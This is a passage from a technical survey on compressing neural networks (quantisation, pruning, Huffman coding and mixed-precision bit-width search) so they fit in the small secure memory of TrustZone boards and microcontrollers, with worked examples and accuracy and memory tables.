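3. **Rescale.** If the output's scale is 0.01, M is 0.012. To avoid fractions, the developer's tools write M in advance as 0.768 × 2⁻⁶. The program multiplies by 0.768, which it holds as a large integer, and then shifts the result six binary places to the right. After rounding, this gives 45.
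4. **Clip.** The program forces the result into the range 0 to 255 and stores it in one byte. With an output zero-point of 0, the clipping also does the work of ReLU, a common function that turns negative values into zero.

The output 45 stands for 0.45, and the exact answer is 0.4554. The accumulator is the only large number involved, and the program can reuse it for the next output.

### Storing in few bits and computing in few bits

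Some programs that run a "4-bit network" store the weights in 4 bits but expand them to 8-bit integers or floating-point numbers before multiplying. Others also use few bits for the arithmetic and the activations. In the inequality W + P + C ≤ M, storing weights in few bits reduces only W, while integer arithmetic also reduces P, the peak size of activations and scratch data.

The table shows how much this matters for the early convolution described before, which has 64 filters on a 56 × 56 grid. Memory is given in MiB.

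| | Weights | Input and output | Scratch buffer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floating point throughout | 0.14 | 1.53 | 6.89 | 8.56 |
| 8-bit weights, floating-point arithmetic | 0.04 | 1.53 | 6.89 | 8.46 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.72 | 2.14 |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.72 | 2.12 |

Integer arithmetic also helps where skip connections limit pruning. The early ResNet-50 block that takes 6.9 MiB in floating point needs about 1.7 MiB with 8-bit activations. Before the addition at the end of the block, the program usually has to convert one input to the scale of the other.

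On the Grapeboard, which has 5 MiB of secure memory, 8-bit activations reduce the working data of the last convolution from about 1.1 MiB to 0.3 MiB. With 4-bit weights for the last two layers as well, the total is about 3 MiB. If the secure world's runtime takes 1 MiB, about 1 MiB is left for code and the second layer fits. If the runtime takes 2 MiB, the layer still doesn't fit.

Published accuracy figures often don't show which kind of program a network would need. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels of evidence. At the first, researchers simulate low-bit effects in floating point. At the second, they model integer ranges and rounding but have no integer code to run. At the third, matrix multiplications run on integers but some other functions stay in floating point, and at the fourth, everything runs on integers.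 Only the third and fourth levels show that a program can save activation memory.

### One scale per layer or per channel

The simplest scheme uses one scale for all the weights in a layer. It fails when channels have very different ranges, and Jacob and colleagues saw ranges differ by more than 100-fold. If the widest channel covers −1 to 1, an 8-bit step is about 0.008, so a channel whose weights lie within ±0.01 has only three possible values.

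This problem is severe in MobileNetV2 because many of its layers are depthwise convolutions, where each filter reads a single channel and has only nine weights. In tests by Nagel and colleagues, rounding it to 8 bits with one scale per layer cut its accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12%, and using a separate scale for each output channel brought it back to 70.65%. At 4 bytes each, the extra scales add only 4,000 bytes to an output layer with 1,000 classes and 1,024,000 bytes of weights.

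If the hardware supports only one scale per layer, the developer can even out the channels' weight ranges beforehand. When the function between two layers is ReLU, the developer can multiply one channel's weights by a positive number and divide the weights that read this channel in the next layer by the same number without changing the network's output. MobileNetV2 reached 70.92% accuracy with one scale per layer after this step and a related adjustment to the biases.

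*ShiftQAT* (Buyuksolak, Okman and Ulkar, 2026) describes even stricter limits on the MAX78002, a microcontroller with a built-in neural network accelerator. The chip can rescale a layer's output only by shifting bits, so every scale must be a power of two, and it stores biases in 8 bits. When trained to satisfy the rules on scales, MobileNetV2 lost 1.0 point of accuracy and ResNet-18 lost 0.6 at 8 bits.

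### Quantising after training or during it

A developer can quantise a trained network directly. Quantising the weights requires no data. The ranges of the activations depend on the input, so the developer finds them by running sample data through the network. Nagel and colleagues say that 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images are usually enough.

Rounding each weight to the nearest step is a poor choice at 4 bits. Errors in a sum can cancel, so rounding some weights to the farther step may keep the layer's output closer to the original. When Nagel and colleagues rounded ResNet-18's first layer to 4 bits in 100 random ways, the best result beat rounding to nearest by more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Their method, AdaRound, searches for good rounding choices layer by layer, without labels or full retraining. With 4-bit weights in every layer, ResNet-18's accuracy was 23.99% with rounding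 to nearest and 68.60% with AdaRound.

These are their results for the whole procedure, with a scale for each weight channel and 8-bit activations:

| Network | Floating point | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 69.68% | 69.56% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.07% | 75.88% | 75.43% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.72% | 71.16% | 69.79% |
| EfficientNet lite | 75.42% | 75.39% | 74.01% |

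Quantisation-aware training simulates rounding while the network trains, so that the weights can adapt to it. The software keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, rounds them for each forward pass, and applies the updates to the copy, where small changes can build up. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training would get no gradient from it. The usual fix, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1 inside the quantisation range and 0 outside it, which is mathematically wrong but works well in practice.

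Quantisation-aware training requires a training run with labelled data. With 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and one scale per layer, Nagel and colleagues used it to raise MobileNetV2's accuracy from 69.21% to 70.17%, and ResNet-18's from 68.62% to 69.76%, slightly above the original network. At 8 bits the gain is rarely worth the effort. Training matters more when activations go below 8 bits. Quantising only the activations to 4 bits after training left ResNet-18 at 59.07% and MobileNetV2 at 30.94%, even with the best range setting they tried. This is a good reason to keep activations at 8 bits, which limits the saving in P to a factor of four compared with 32-bit floating point.

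### Packing weights below 8 bits

Processors address memory in bytes, so a program must pack two 4-bit weights into each byte to save memory. The weights 11 and 6, for example, become 11 × 16 + 6 = 182. To recover them, the program shifts 182 four binary places to the right to get 11, and masks off the upper four bits of 182 to get 6. Three-bit weights are more awkward, because eight of them fill three bytes and some cross a byte boundary.

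Arm's processors have vector instructions that multiply many 8-bit numbers at once, but no equivalent for 4-bit numbers, as Schroeder (2026) explains in *Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse—and Where Mixed-Precision Recovery Stops*. Schroeder ran EfficientNet-B0, a compact image network, on an ordinary processor:

| Format | File size | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floating point | 20.43 MB | 9.81 ms |
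| 8-bit integers | 6.00 MB | 6.65 ms |
| Mostly 4-bit weights | 3.59 MB | 15.43 ms |
| Packed 3-bit weights | 2.47 MB | 376.8 ms |

The 8-bit version was smaller and faster than the original, while the 4-bit version took 2.3 times as long as the 8-bit. The 3-bit time comes from Schroeder's own program, which unpacks into floating-point numbers, so better code could probably reduce it a lot.

Unpacking can also cancel the memory saving. The large convolution on the Grapeboard takes 2.25 MiB at 4 bits. A program that expands the whole layer to 8 bits before computing needs another 4.5 MiB, so it uses more memory than if the layer were stored at 8 bits. A program that expands one filter at a time needs a buffer of only 4,608 bytes. To get the full saving, a developer has to check both the file size and how the inference library unpacks weights.

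### Floating-point and vector instructions in the secure world

Trusted applications on Cortex-A chips can use vector and floating-point instructions. According to OP-TEE's FAQ, developers can use NEON, Arm's vector instructions. Mo and colleagues ran floating-point layers in TrustZone for *DarkneTZ*. On these chips, integer arithmetic can save memory and time but is not required.

Jacob and colleagues describe how to speed up 8-bit NEON code by keeping weights between −127 and 127, excluding −128. The sum of two products then always fits in 16 bits, so the processor can add products in pairs before adding them to the 32-bit accumulator. On one fast phone core, outside the secure world, 8-bit arithmetic cut the running time of their face detector from 337 to 154 ms.

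Floating point may not be available on microcontrollers. Trusted Firmware-M is an open-source base for secure-world software on Cortex-M chips. According to its *Floating-Point Support*, the secure side disables floating point unless the developer turns it on when building the firmware. A developer who turns it on and supplies the normal-world program must also enable the floating-point unit there, or the program can fault. Integer-only inference avoids the issue and saves RAM.

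### Small vision networks

Small image networks lose almost no accuracy at 8 bits. In Schroeder's tests, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell only from 72.86% to 72.81%. With simple rounding after training, it fell to 23.03% with 4-bit weights and 0.30% with 3-bit weights, even though the activations stayed in floating point.

Most of the accuracy loss came from the first stage after the input layer, which holds 0.03% of the weights. Quantising only that stage to 3 bits lowered accuracy by 47.6 points. Its depthwise filters have nine weights each, so rounding errors are unlikely to average out, and the distorted output feeds into later layers. When Schroeder kept 13,952 early weights at 8 bits and the rest at 4, accuracy rose from 23.03% to 65.95%. With better clipping, updated normalisation statistics, a separate bit width for each layer and one more round of training, the network reached 68.98%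 at an average of 3.56 bits.

The collapse at 4 bits is due more to simple rounding than to 4-bit weights. In tests by Nagel and colleagues, MobileNetV2's accuracy with 4-bit weights fell to between 18% and 27% using per-channel scales and rounding to nearest, but was 69.79% using their full procedure. Schroeder found that networks early in training lost less than 1.6 points at low precision, while fully trained ones lost tens of points. A quick trial on a half-trained network can therefore give far too optimistic results.

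Below 4 bits, networks still lose accuracy even with quantisation-aware training. In results collected by Song and colleagues, one method that quantised both the weights and the activations of ResNet-18 raised its accuracy by 0.7 points over the floating-point network at 4 bits, but lowered it by 0.8 points at 3 bits and 3.3 points at 2 bits. AlexNet lost 9.8 points with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations.

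Compact networks do worse at these widths. Schroeder trained EfficientNet-B0 with 3-bit weights in every layer, and its accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 65.2%, depending on the random seed and on when the simulated rounding started. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) reports 23.89% for MobileNetV2 with 2-bit weights and activations, quantised after training. In *Enhancing Quantization-Aware Training on Edge Devices via Relative Entropy Coreset Selection* (2025), MobileNetV2 reached 56.36% with 2-bit weights and 68.69% with 3-bit weights, but the activations stayed in floating point during training.

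Four-bit weights can still be worthwhile on a microcontroller, though they may not be enough on their own. The MAX78002 has 2,340 KiB of weight memory, which is too little for full-size ImageNet networks. Buyuksolak and colleagues therefore mixed 4-bit and 8-bit weights, made the networks narrower and shrank the input images to 128 × 128 pixels. MobileNetV2 then reached 62.8% accuracy and ResNet-18 53.2%, compared with 69.0% and 67.9% for the full-size versions with 4-bit weights in simulation. Most of that gap probably comes from the narrower networks and smaller images.

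### Language models on devices

Quantising weights to four bits now barely reduces language models' accuracy on ordinary question-answering tests. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, quantised six trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and averaged their accuracy over ten tests. The full-precision models scored 64.3%. GPTQ corrects rounding errors in a single pass, AWQ searches for better scales, and SignRound V2 adjusts both the rounding and the scales over 200 steps.

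| Bits per weight | Round to nearest | GPTQ | AWQ | SignRound V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 62.7% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 63.3% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 57.6% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 30.8% | 53.6% |

At 4 bits the choice of method hardly matters, but at 2 bits only the slower search keeps the models usable. AQLM, which represents weights as sums of entries from a learned table, kept 59.6% at about 2 bits. Larger models also lose less. With SignRound V2 at 2 bits, a model with 70 billion weights lost about 6 points, while the smaller models lost almost 11. However, only the smaller models have any prospect of running in secure memory.

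Quantisation-aware training narrows the gap. In results listed by Song and colleagues, a method called EfficientQAT raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 5.47 to 5.81 at 3 bits and to 6.86 at 2 bits. The 2-bit model uses one scale for every 64 weights, so if each scale takes 16 bits, the model needs about 14% of its original 16-bit size. LLaMA-2-7B pruned to 95% sparsity took 13%, and the best perplexity that Jang and colleagues reached at that sparsity was 13.48. In this rough comparison at similar memory, quantisation does much less harm to the model than pruning.

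Multiple-choice tests and perplexity miss some of the damage from quantisation, because errors build up over long answers. *Right On Q* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on mathematics and programming. After quantisation to 2 or 3 bits, the models got stuck repeating the same sentence or calculation much more often than at full precision, where this almost never happened. Training on text that the model itself had generated reduced the problem. On a programming test, the 4-billion-weight model scored 46.64% at 2 bits with this training and 28.34% with an earlier method.

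Models that also process images show a similar pattern. *PlantVLM-Edge* (2026) reports on two models that diagnose plant diseases from photographs, run on the same type of NVIDIA board that Vandenberghe and colleagues used. Eight-bit weights changed the models' ROUGE-L scores, which measure the overlap between a model's answer and a reference text, by at most 0.3 points. Four-bit weights lowered them by 0.3% to 3.1%, with larger losses for the smaller model. Unlike EfficientNet-B0, these models also ran faster with fewer bits, because a language model must read all its weights from memory for each word or word fragment it writes, and smaller weights take less time to read.

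To use 1-bit weights, developers have to train the model with them from the start. In *LQA* (2026), rounding the image-reading part of an existing model gave 61.85% accuracy at 3 bits, 46.89% at 2 bits and 2.87% at 1 bit. The BitNet language models have 1-bit weights, or weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, from the beginning of training. A weight with three possible values carries about 1.58 bits of information, although a simple program stores it in 2 bits. BitNet keeps its activations at 8 bits.

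*pQuant* (2026) builds on this design with about 1.3 bits per weight on average. Its model with 2.6 billion weights beat a 16-bit LLaMA-2 model with half as many weights, and would take about 0.4 GB compared with 2.6 GB for the LLaMA-2 model. Such models are also becoming easier to get. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) lists models that the company PrismML released in 2026, which have up to 8 billion weights stored at 1 or 1.58 bits each. An 8-billion-weight model still needs 1 GB at 1 bit per weight, many times the secure memory of most boards.

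## Deep compression: small files and working memory

Pruning reduces the number of weights and quantisation reduces the bits used to store each one, so developers can use both on the same network. The best-known combination is Deep Compression, which Han, Mao and Dally published in 2015. It prunes a network, makes the remaining weights share a small set of values, and compresses the result with Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes. The method cut AlexNet's file from 240 MB to 6.9 MB and VGG-16's from 552 MB to 11.3 MB without loss of accuracy. Both files are smaller than the 14 MiB (14.7 MB) available to a trusted application on the HiKey 960 in *DarkneTZ*, but an ordinary program would need far more than 14 MiB of memory to run either network.

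### The three stages on a small layer

Suppose a layer has six inputs and four neurons. At 32 bits each, its 24 weights take 768 bits.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.47 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −1.20 |
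| Neuron 4 | 0.89 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.51 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The first stage is the loop of pruning and retraining described earlier. Removing every weight smaller than 0.1 in magnitude leaves eight. This example ignores the small changes retraining would make to their values. Row by row, the gaps before the kept weights are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 0 and 2 zeros, so each gap fits in 2 bits. The weights take 256 bits and the gaps take 16.

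In the second stage, k-means clustering sorts the eight weights into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. With four groups, 0.92, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.89 all become 0.91, and −0.47 and −0.51 become −0.49. The values 0.41 and −1.20 each get a group of their own. The file now stores only a 2-bit code for each weight and a table of the four shared values. The shared values don't have to be evenly spaced, as they are in ordinary quantisation, so the extreme weight −1.20 does not make the others less precise.

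More training then adjusts the shared values. In each step, the software adds up the gradients of all the weights in a group, multiplies the total by the step size, and subtracts the result from their shared value. If the four weights at 0.91 have gradients of 0.10, −0.02, 0.05 and 0.07, the total is 0.20, and with a step size of 0.1 the shared value falls to 0.89.

The third stage, Huffman coding, loses no information. The value 0.91 occurs four times, −0.49 twice and the other two once each, so they get the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each one ends. The eight weights take 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 14 bits. Five of the eight gaps are 2, so Huffman coding also shortens the gaps, to 13 bits.

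| Bits after each stage | Weights | Gaps | Shared values | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 768 | 0 | 0 | 768 |
| Pruning | 256 | 16 | 0 | 272 |
| Clustering | 16 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| Huffman coding | 14 | 13 | 128 | 155 |

The shared values dominate the total only because the layer is tiny. A table of 32 values takes 128 bytes in a layer of any size. The file also has to hold the table of Huffman codes, which is similarly small.

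### Results for AlexNet and VGG-16

Han, Mao and Dally used 256 shared values for each convolutional layer and 32 for each fully connected layer, so most weights needed 5 bits before Huffman coding.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original file | 240 MB | 552 MB |
| Kept weights after pruning, without gaps | 27 MB | 41 MB |
| After clustering, with gaps | about 9 MB | about 18 MB |
| After Huffman coding | 6.9 MB | 11.3 MB |
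| Accuracy before | 57.22% | 68.50% |
| Accuracy after | 57.22% | 68.83% |

Pruning reduces file size the most and Huffman coding the least. Huffman coding takes about a fifth off AlexNet's clustered file and over a third off VGG-16's. As with pruning alone, networks without very large fully connected layers shrink less. Deep compression reduced GoogLeNet from 28 MB to 2.8 MB and SqueezeNet from 4.8 MB to 0.47 MB, about a factor of ten in each case.

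### Why a small file can need a lot of memory

Huffman codes vary in length, so a program can't find the thousandth weight without decoding the 999 before it. The simple solution is to decode the whole file when the trusted application starts, but that undoes the third stage and returns VGG-16 to about 18 MB, which is already too much for the HiKey 960.

Ordinary matrix routines undo the other two stages as well, because they expect an array with every weight in its place. AlexNet's largest layer has 9,216 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and pruning keeps 9% of its weights. Its size in memory depends on the form in which the program keeps it (the pruned rows assume 4-bit gaps and include padding):

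| Form of the weights in memory | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary array, 32 bits per weight | 151 MB |
| Ordinary array of 5-bit codes, zeros included | 24 MB |
| Pruned, 32 bits per kept weight | 20 MB |
| Pruned and clustered | 5 MB |

This one layer fits under 14.7 MB only if it is both pruned and clustered, and the program can multiply with the weights in that form. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Efficient Mobile DNN Using Trusted Execution Environments*, point out that the usual frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, allocate arrays of fixed size, so a pruned network takes as much memory as the original.

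Activations are also a problem because Deep Compression does not compress them. According to Hu and colleagues, VGG-16 needs over 630 MB of memory to run, at least 78 MB more than its weights take up. Its second convolution reads and writes 64 channels on a 224 × 224 grid, so its input and output alone take 25.7 MB in floating point, and the network would not fit in secure memory even without its weights. SqueezeNet's compressed file is 0.47 MB, but the output of its first layer takes about 4.7 MB.

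### Decoding in blocks and multiplying in sparse form

A program can keep most of the savings if it never expands the whole network. A sparse multiplication routine preserves the savings of the first two stages by working directly on the pruned weights and looking up each shared value as needed. To preserve the third stage's savings as well, the developer splits each layer into blocks, codes them separately and records where each one starts. The program then decodes one block into a buffer, uses it and overwrites it with the next. In the inequality W + P + C ≤ M, W becomes the size of the compressed weights, P grows by the size of the buffer, and C grows by the size of the decoder, which also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

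By a rough estimate, AlexNet's first convolution on the HiKey 960 needs about 6.2 MB in floating point for its input, output and Darknet's scratch buffer, and would need 1.5 MB with 8-bit activations. The last row assumes that VGG-16 runs without a scratch buffer.

| | Weights | Activations and scratch | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, clustered, floating-point activations | 8.9 MB | 6.2 MB | 15.1 MB |
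| AlexNet, clustered, 8-bit activations | 8.9 MB | 1.5 MB | 10.4 MB |
| AlexNet, Huffman-coded in blocks, floating-point activations | 6.9 MB | 6.2 MB | 13.1 MB |
| VGG-16, Huffman-coded in blocks, 8-bit activations | 11.3 MB | 6.4 MB | 17.7 MB |

All of AlexNet could therefore fit in 14.7 MB with a sparse routine and either 8-bit activations or block decoding, though block decoding without 8-bit activations leaves only 1.6 MB for code and stack. VGG-16 doesn't fit under any of these assumptions if the program holds a layer's whole input and output in memory.

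Working memory depends heavily on the size of the block that is decompressed at once. TensorFlow Lite Micro, the microcontroller version of TensorFlow Lite, can keep weights compressed, but Open Se Cura's *TFLM compression changes* give each layer a scratch buffer for its decompressed weights. This saves flash but uses RAM, which is usually scarcer on a microcontroller.

### Hardware that computes on the compressed form

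Han, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *EIE*, designed a chip for networks that have gone through the first two stages but not Huffman coding. Each stored weight takes one byte, with 4 bits for its code and 4 for its gap, and the chip stores the layer by columns, one per input. For each nonzero input, it goes through that input's column, looks up each code's 16-bit value in a 16-entry table, multiplies that value by the input, and adds the product to the right output. About 70% of the activations in these networks are zero, and the chip skips their columns.

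Sixty-four of the chip's processing units hold all the fully connected layers of AlexNet. Each unit has 162 KB of memory, about 10 MB in total, including space for activations and column pointers. In simulation, the chip was on average 189 times as fast as a desktop processor running the uncompressed layers.

The same tests show why the designers wanted special hardware. On the desktop processor, the sparse version of AlexNet's largest layer took 3.1 ms for one image, compared with 7.5 ms for the ordinary version. Pruning had removed 91% of the weights, but the index lookups limited the speedup to about 2.5 times. When the processor handled 64 images together, the sparse version was more than four times slower per image than the ordinary one. A trusted application on a phone usually handles one input at a time, so the single-image comparison is the relevant one, and in that case a sparse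 routine saves both memory and time.

### Running from compressed weights on ordinary processors

Phones and embedded boards have no EIE, so researchers have recently tried to get similar savings on standard processors. Most of this work concerns language models, but the techniques don't depend on the size of the network.

Huffman coding can further compress weights that are already quantised, because small values are much more common than large ones. Sanyal, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *EntroLLM*, coded 8-bit and 4-bit language models and decoded them on the four Arm cores of an NVIDIA Jetson board. Decoding the 8-bit version of Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, took 6.66 seconds. This happens once for each text, so the expanded weights presumably stay in memory while the model writes. If so, the coding saves storage but not working memory.

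Their speed, about 570 million codes per second, still allows an estimate. AlexNet's compressed file has about 13 million codes and gaps, so decoding all of it block by block for every image would take roughly 25 ms on those four cores, or 0.1 seconds on one. That is slow but bearable for a photograph, whereas a language model would have to decode all its weights again for every word or word fragment.

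Three of the same researchers later measured how much Huffman decoding slows a model. In *LazyWeights*, Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026) split each matrix into tiles of 64 × 256 weights that a graphics processor can decode independently. At one byte per weight, an expanded tile takes 16 KiB. On one board, decoding in software made the models run 2.5 to 3.2 times slower than they did with the same weights stored without Huffman coding. The researchers propose a small decoding circuit to remove the slowdown, but its speed is projected from measurements and circuit simulations rather than measured on a finished chip.

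The savings were also smaller than the earlier work suggested. For the language model Mistral-7B, *EntroLLM* reports about 1.6 bits per weight with a perplexity 1.5% above the original, while *LazyWeights* needs 3.4 bits for the same increase. The 3.4-bit figure is the safer guide because llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, can load the same weights without any changes. Huffman coding by itself saved 6% to 21%.

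Slow decoding can still be worthwhile when memory is the limit. Mistral-7B doesn't fit in the memory of a 4 GB Jetson Nano, so the program must read part of it from storage for every word fragment. At the stricter of two quality limits, the Huffman-coded model took 3.4 seconds per fragment even with software decoding, compared with 22.6 seconds for llama.cpp. At the looser limit, llama.cpp's file was small enough for the operating system to keep it in spare memory, and the two took about the same time.

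Other recent results for graphics processors vary. In *Float8@2bits* (2026), decoding one block of layers at a time made language models 1.5 to 2 times slower than with uncompressed 16-bit weights. One such block of LLaMA-2-7B takes about 200 MB at 8 bits, so that buffer alone would overflow most secure memory. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) uses small tiles and never lays out the full weights in main memory. In *EntroPack* (2026), rebuilding the weights took 81% of the processor's time when the model wrote one text at a time. *MINE* (2026) reports faster output for a single user, because reading fewer bytes from memory saved more time than decoding added. Trusted applications mostly run on ordinary processor cores, which can decode far fewer streams at once, so the slower results are probably the better guide for TrustZone.

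Clustered weights avoid most of this overhead, because every code has the same length. Gope, Mansell and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Optimized Kernels and Fine-Grained Codebooks for LLM Inference on Arm CPUs*, divide the weights into groups and assign each group the best of a few small tables. With 2-bit codes, a table holds four 8-bit integers, so four tables fit in one 128-bit register. The routine looks up the values as it multiplies and never writes the expanded weights back to main memory. Because the shared values are integers, the arithmetic can be done in integers too. They tested this on Arm server processors, outside any secure world, but it relies on the kind of vector instructions that trusted applications can also use.

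A program can also avoid expanding the weights. If a neuron has the weights 0.91, 0.91, −0.49 and 0.91, and its inputs are 2, 3, 1 and 5, the program can add up the inputs that share a weight and then compute 0.91 × 10 − 0.49 × 1 = 8.61. *Decode Late, Multiply Once* (Tapson, 2026) generalises this idea, which earlier chip designs had used for clustered networks. With 4-bit codes, a sum over 1,024 inputs needs 16 multiplications instead of 1,024, and the program holds 16 running totals in place of the expanded weights. The method gives exact results in integer arithmetic and works with any table of shared values. However, standard vector instructions are poor at adding numbers into totals that a code selects, so most of the speedup requires new hardware.

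*Ternix* (2026) does something similar on existing Arm and Intel-type processors, for a language model whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1. Three such weights have 27 possible combinations, so they fit in 5 bits. For every three inputs, the program computes all 27 possible sums once, and each neuron then looks up the one that matches its weights. The large layers stay packed at about 1.67 bits per weight while the model runs. But the program expands 48 small matrices in advance for speed, and these take 12 MiB, most of the memory available to a trusted application on the HiKey 960.

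## Choosing bit widths for a memory limit

Most of the compressed networks described so far use the same number of bits in every layer. Deep Compression gave convolutions longer codes than fully connected layers, but Han, Mao and Dally picked those widths by hand. Giving each layer its own width is called mixed precision. Several methods now choose the widths automatically, and a few do so to fit a memory limit.

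### What a single width wastes

Layers differ greatly in size. Taking one bit off every weight frees 576 KiB in the large Grapeboard convolution, which goes from 512 to 1,024 channels, but only 125 KiB in the 1,024-to-1,000 output layer.

Layers also differ in how much rounding hurts them, and the sensitive ones are often small. Keeping the tiny early stage of Schroeder's EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, for example, takes almost no memory. A developer limited to one width for the whole network must either round that stage too coarsely or use far too many bits everywhere else.

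The speed of a given bit width also depends on the chip. In *HAQ*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) searched for the fastest widths for MobileNetV1, an early compact image network, on three accelerator designs. The best widths for one design took 85.24 ms per image on another, compared with 64.29 ms for the best widths for that second design.

Trying every combination of bit widths is impossible. ResNet-50 has about 50 layers, and with eight possible widths for each layer's weights and eight for its activations, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or roughly 10⁹⁰.

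### How HAQ picks the widths

HAQ uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The agent goes through the network layer by layer, choosing one bit width for the weights and one for the activations.

Before each choice, the agent receives ten numbers, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a convolution, seven of these are the layer's position, numbers of input and output channels, filter size, stride (how far the filter moves at each step), input grid size and number of weights. Two more indicate whether the layer is depthwise and whether the choice is for weights or activations. The last is the agent's previous action.

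The agent answers with a number *a* between 0 and 1, which the software turns into a width *b* between 2 and 8 bits:

b = round(1.5 + 7a)

An answer of 0.4 gives 4.3, which rounds to 4 bits for the layer. The answer is continuous, rather than a choice among seven separate options, because separate options would not show that 2 bits is a more extreme choice than 4.

Once every layer has a bit width, a simulator of the target chip returns the time and energy the network would need. If either is over budget, the software lowers the widths one layer after another until both are within it. The same procedure works with a limit on model size, where the software only has to add up the sizes of the weights.

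The software then rounds the network to the chosen widths, trains it for one more pass over the data and measures its accuracy. The agent's score is

0.1 × (accuracy after quantisation − original accuracy)

The score doesn't include time or memory, because the network already meets the budget before the agent receives the score. To save time, the search trains on only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After the last round, the developer trains the network with the best combination on the full dataset.

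### HAQ against fixed widths

The table shows MobileNetV1 on a simulated accelerator for small devices. The fixed-width versions keep the first layer at 8 bits.

| Widths | Accuracy | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 70.82% | 96.20 ms |
| 6 bits | 70.46% | 70.67 ms |
| HAQ, same time as 6 bits | 71.20% | 70.35 ms |
| 4 bits | 62.44% | 45.45 ms |
| HAQ, same time as 4 bits | 67.40% | 45.51 ms |

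In the tests on this type of accelerator, networks quantised with HAQ ran 1.4 to 1.95 times faster than 8-bit networks at similar accuracy. On a different accelerator, HAQ cut the energy per image from 31.03 to 16.30 mJ and lost 0.45 points of accuracy.

HAQ's results with a limit on model size matter more for secure memory. In these experiments, Wang and colleagues stored each weight as a code for a shared value, as in Deep Compression. They compared HAQ with networks of the same size that used one code length throughout.

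| Size equal to | MobileNetV1, one width | MobileNetV1, HAQ | MobileNetV2, one width | MobileNetV2, HAQ | ResNet-50, one width | ResNet-50, HAQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits per weight | 71.14% | 71.74% | 71.24% | 71.47% | 76.15% | 76.14% |
| 3 bits per weight | 65.93% | 67.66% | 68.00% | 70.90% | 75.10% | 75.30% |
| 2 bits per weight | 37.62% | 57.14% | 58.07% | 66.75% | 68.95% | 70.63% |

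Searching for bit widths improves MobileNetV1's accuracy by 20 points at 2 bits per weight, but the search gains almost nothing at 4 bits. It also helps the compact networks far more than ResNet-50. A developer who can fit the layers at 4 bits per weight probably doesn't need a search.

The best widths also changed with the kind of budget. MobileNets alternate depthwise convolutions with pointwise ones, which use 1 × 1 filters to mix the channels and hold most of the weights. Under a time limit on the small accelerator, the agent gave the depthwise layers fewer bits for their activations, because moving those activations took most of the time. Under a size limit, it gave the depthwise layers more bits for their weights, because those layers have so few weights. Widths tuned for speed are therefore a poor starting point for a memory limit.

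In the inequality W + P + C ≤ M, HAQ's size limit constrains only W, the size of the stored weights. It does not limit P, the peak memory for activations and scratch data.

### A rule that starts from the memory

Rusci, Capotondi and Benini (2019), in *Memory-Driven Mixed Low Precision Quantization For Enabling Deep Network Inference On Microcontrollers*, set limits on both. Their chip, the STM32H7, has 2 MB of flash and 512 kB of RAM, which gives two conditions:

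- the weights of all layers, plus their scales, biases and other fixed data, must fit in flash
- for every layer, the input and output activations together must fit in RAM

The second condition leaves out scratch buffers. Only widths of 2, 4 and 8 bits are allowed, because software can unpack those cheaply.

The method starts with 8 bits everywhere and reduces bit widths by a fixed rule, without any learning. For activations, it goes through the layers from first to last. Where a layer's input and output don't fit in memory together, it cuts the output by one step, from 8 bits to 4 or from 4 to 2, if the output has more bits than the input, or has the same number of bits and is larger. It then goes from last to first, doing the same to the inputs, and repeats both passes until every layer fits.

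For weights, the method calculates each layer's share of the total memory, then lowers the bit width by one step in one of the layers with the largest shares. If several layers are nearly tied, it chooses the earliest, because the last layers usually suffer more from rounding. It repeats this until the weights fit. The developer then retrains the network at the chosen widths.

One example is the MobileNetV1 version with three quarters of the usual channels and 224 × 224 input images. An early layer reads 24 channels on a 112 × 112 grid and writes 48. At 8 bits, its input and output take 301,056 + 602,112 = 903,168 bytes, more than the 512 kB limit. At 4 bits, they take 451,584 bytes and fit. The network's 2.6 million weights take 2.6 MB at 8 bits. The two largest layers are the output layer, with 768,000 weights, and the pointwise convolution before it, with 589,824. Storing both at 4 bits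 saves about 0.7 MB, which is enough for the weights to fit.

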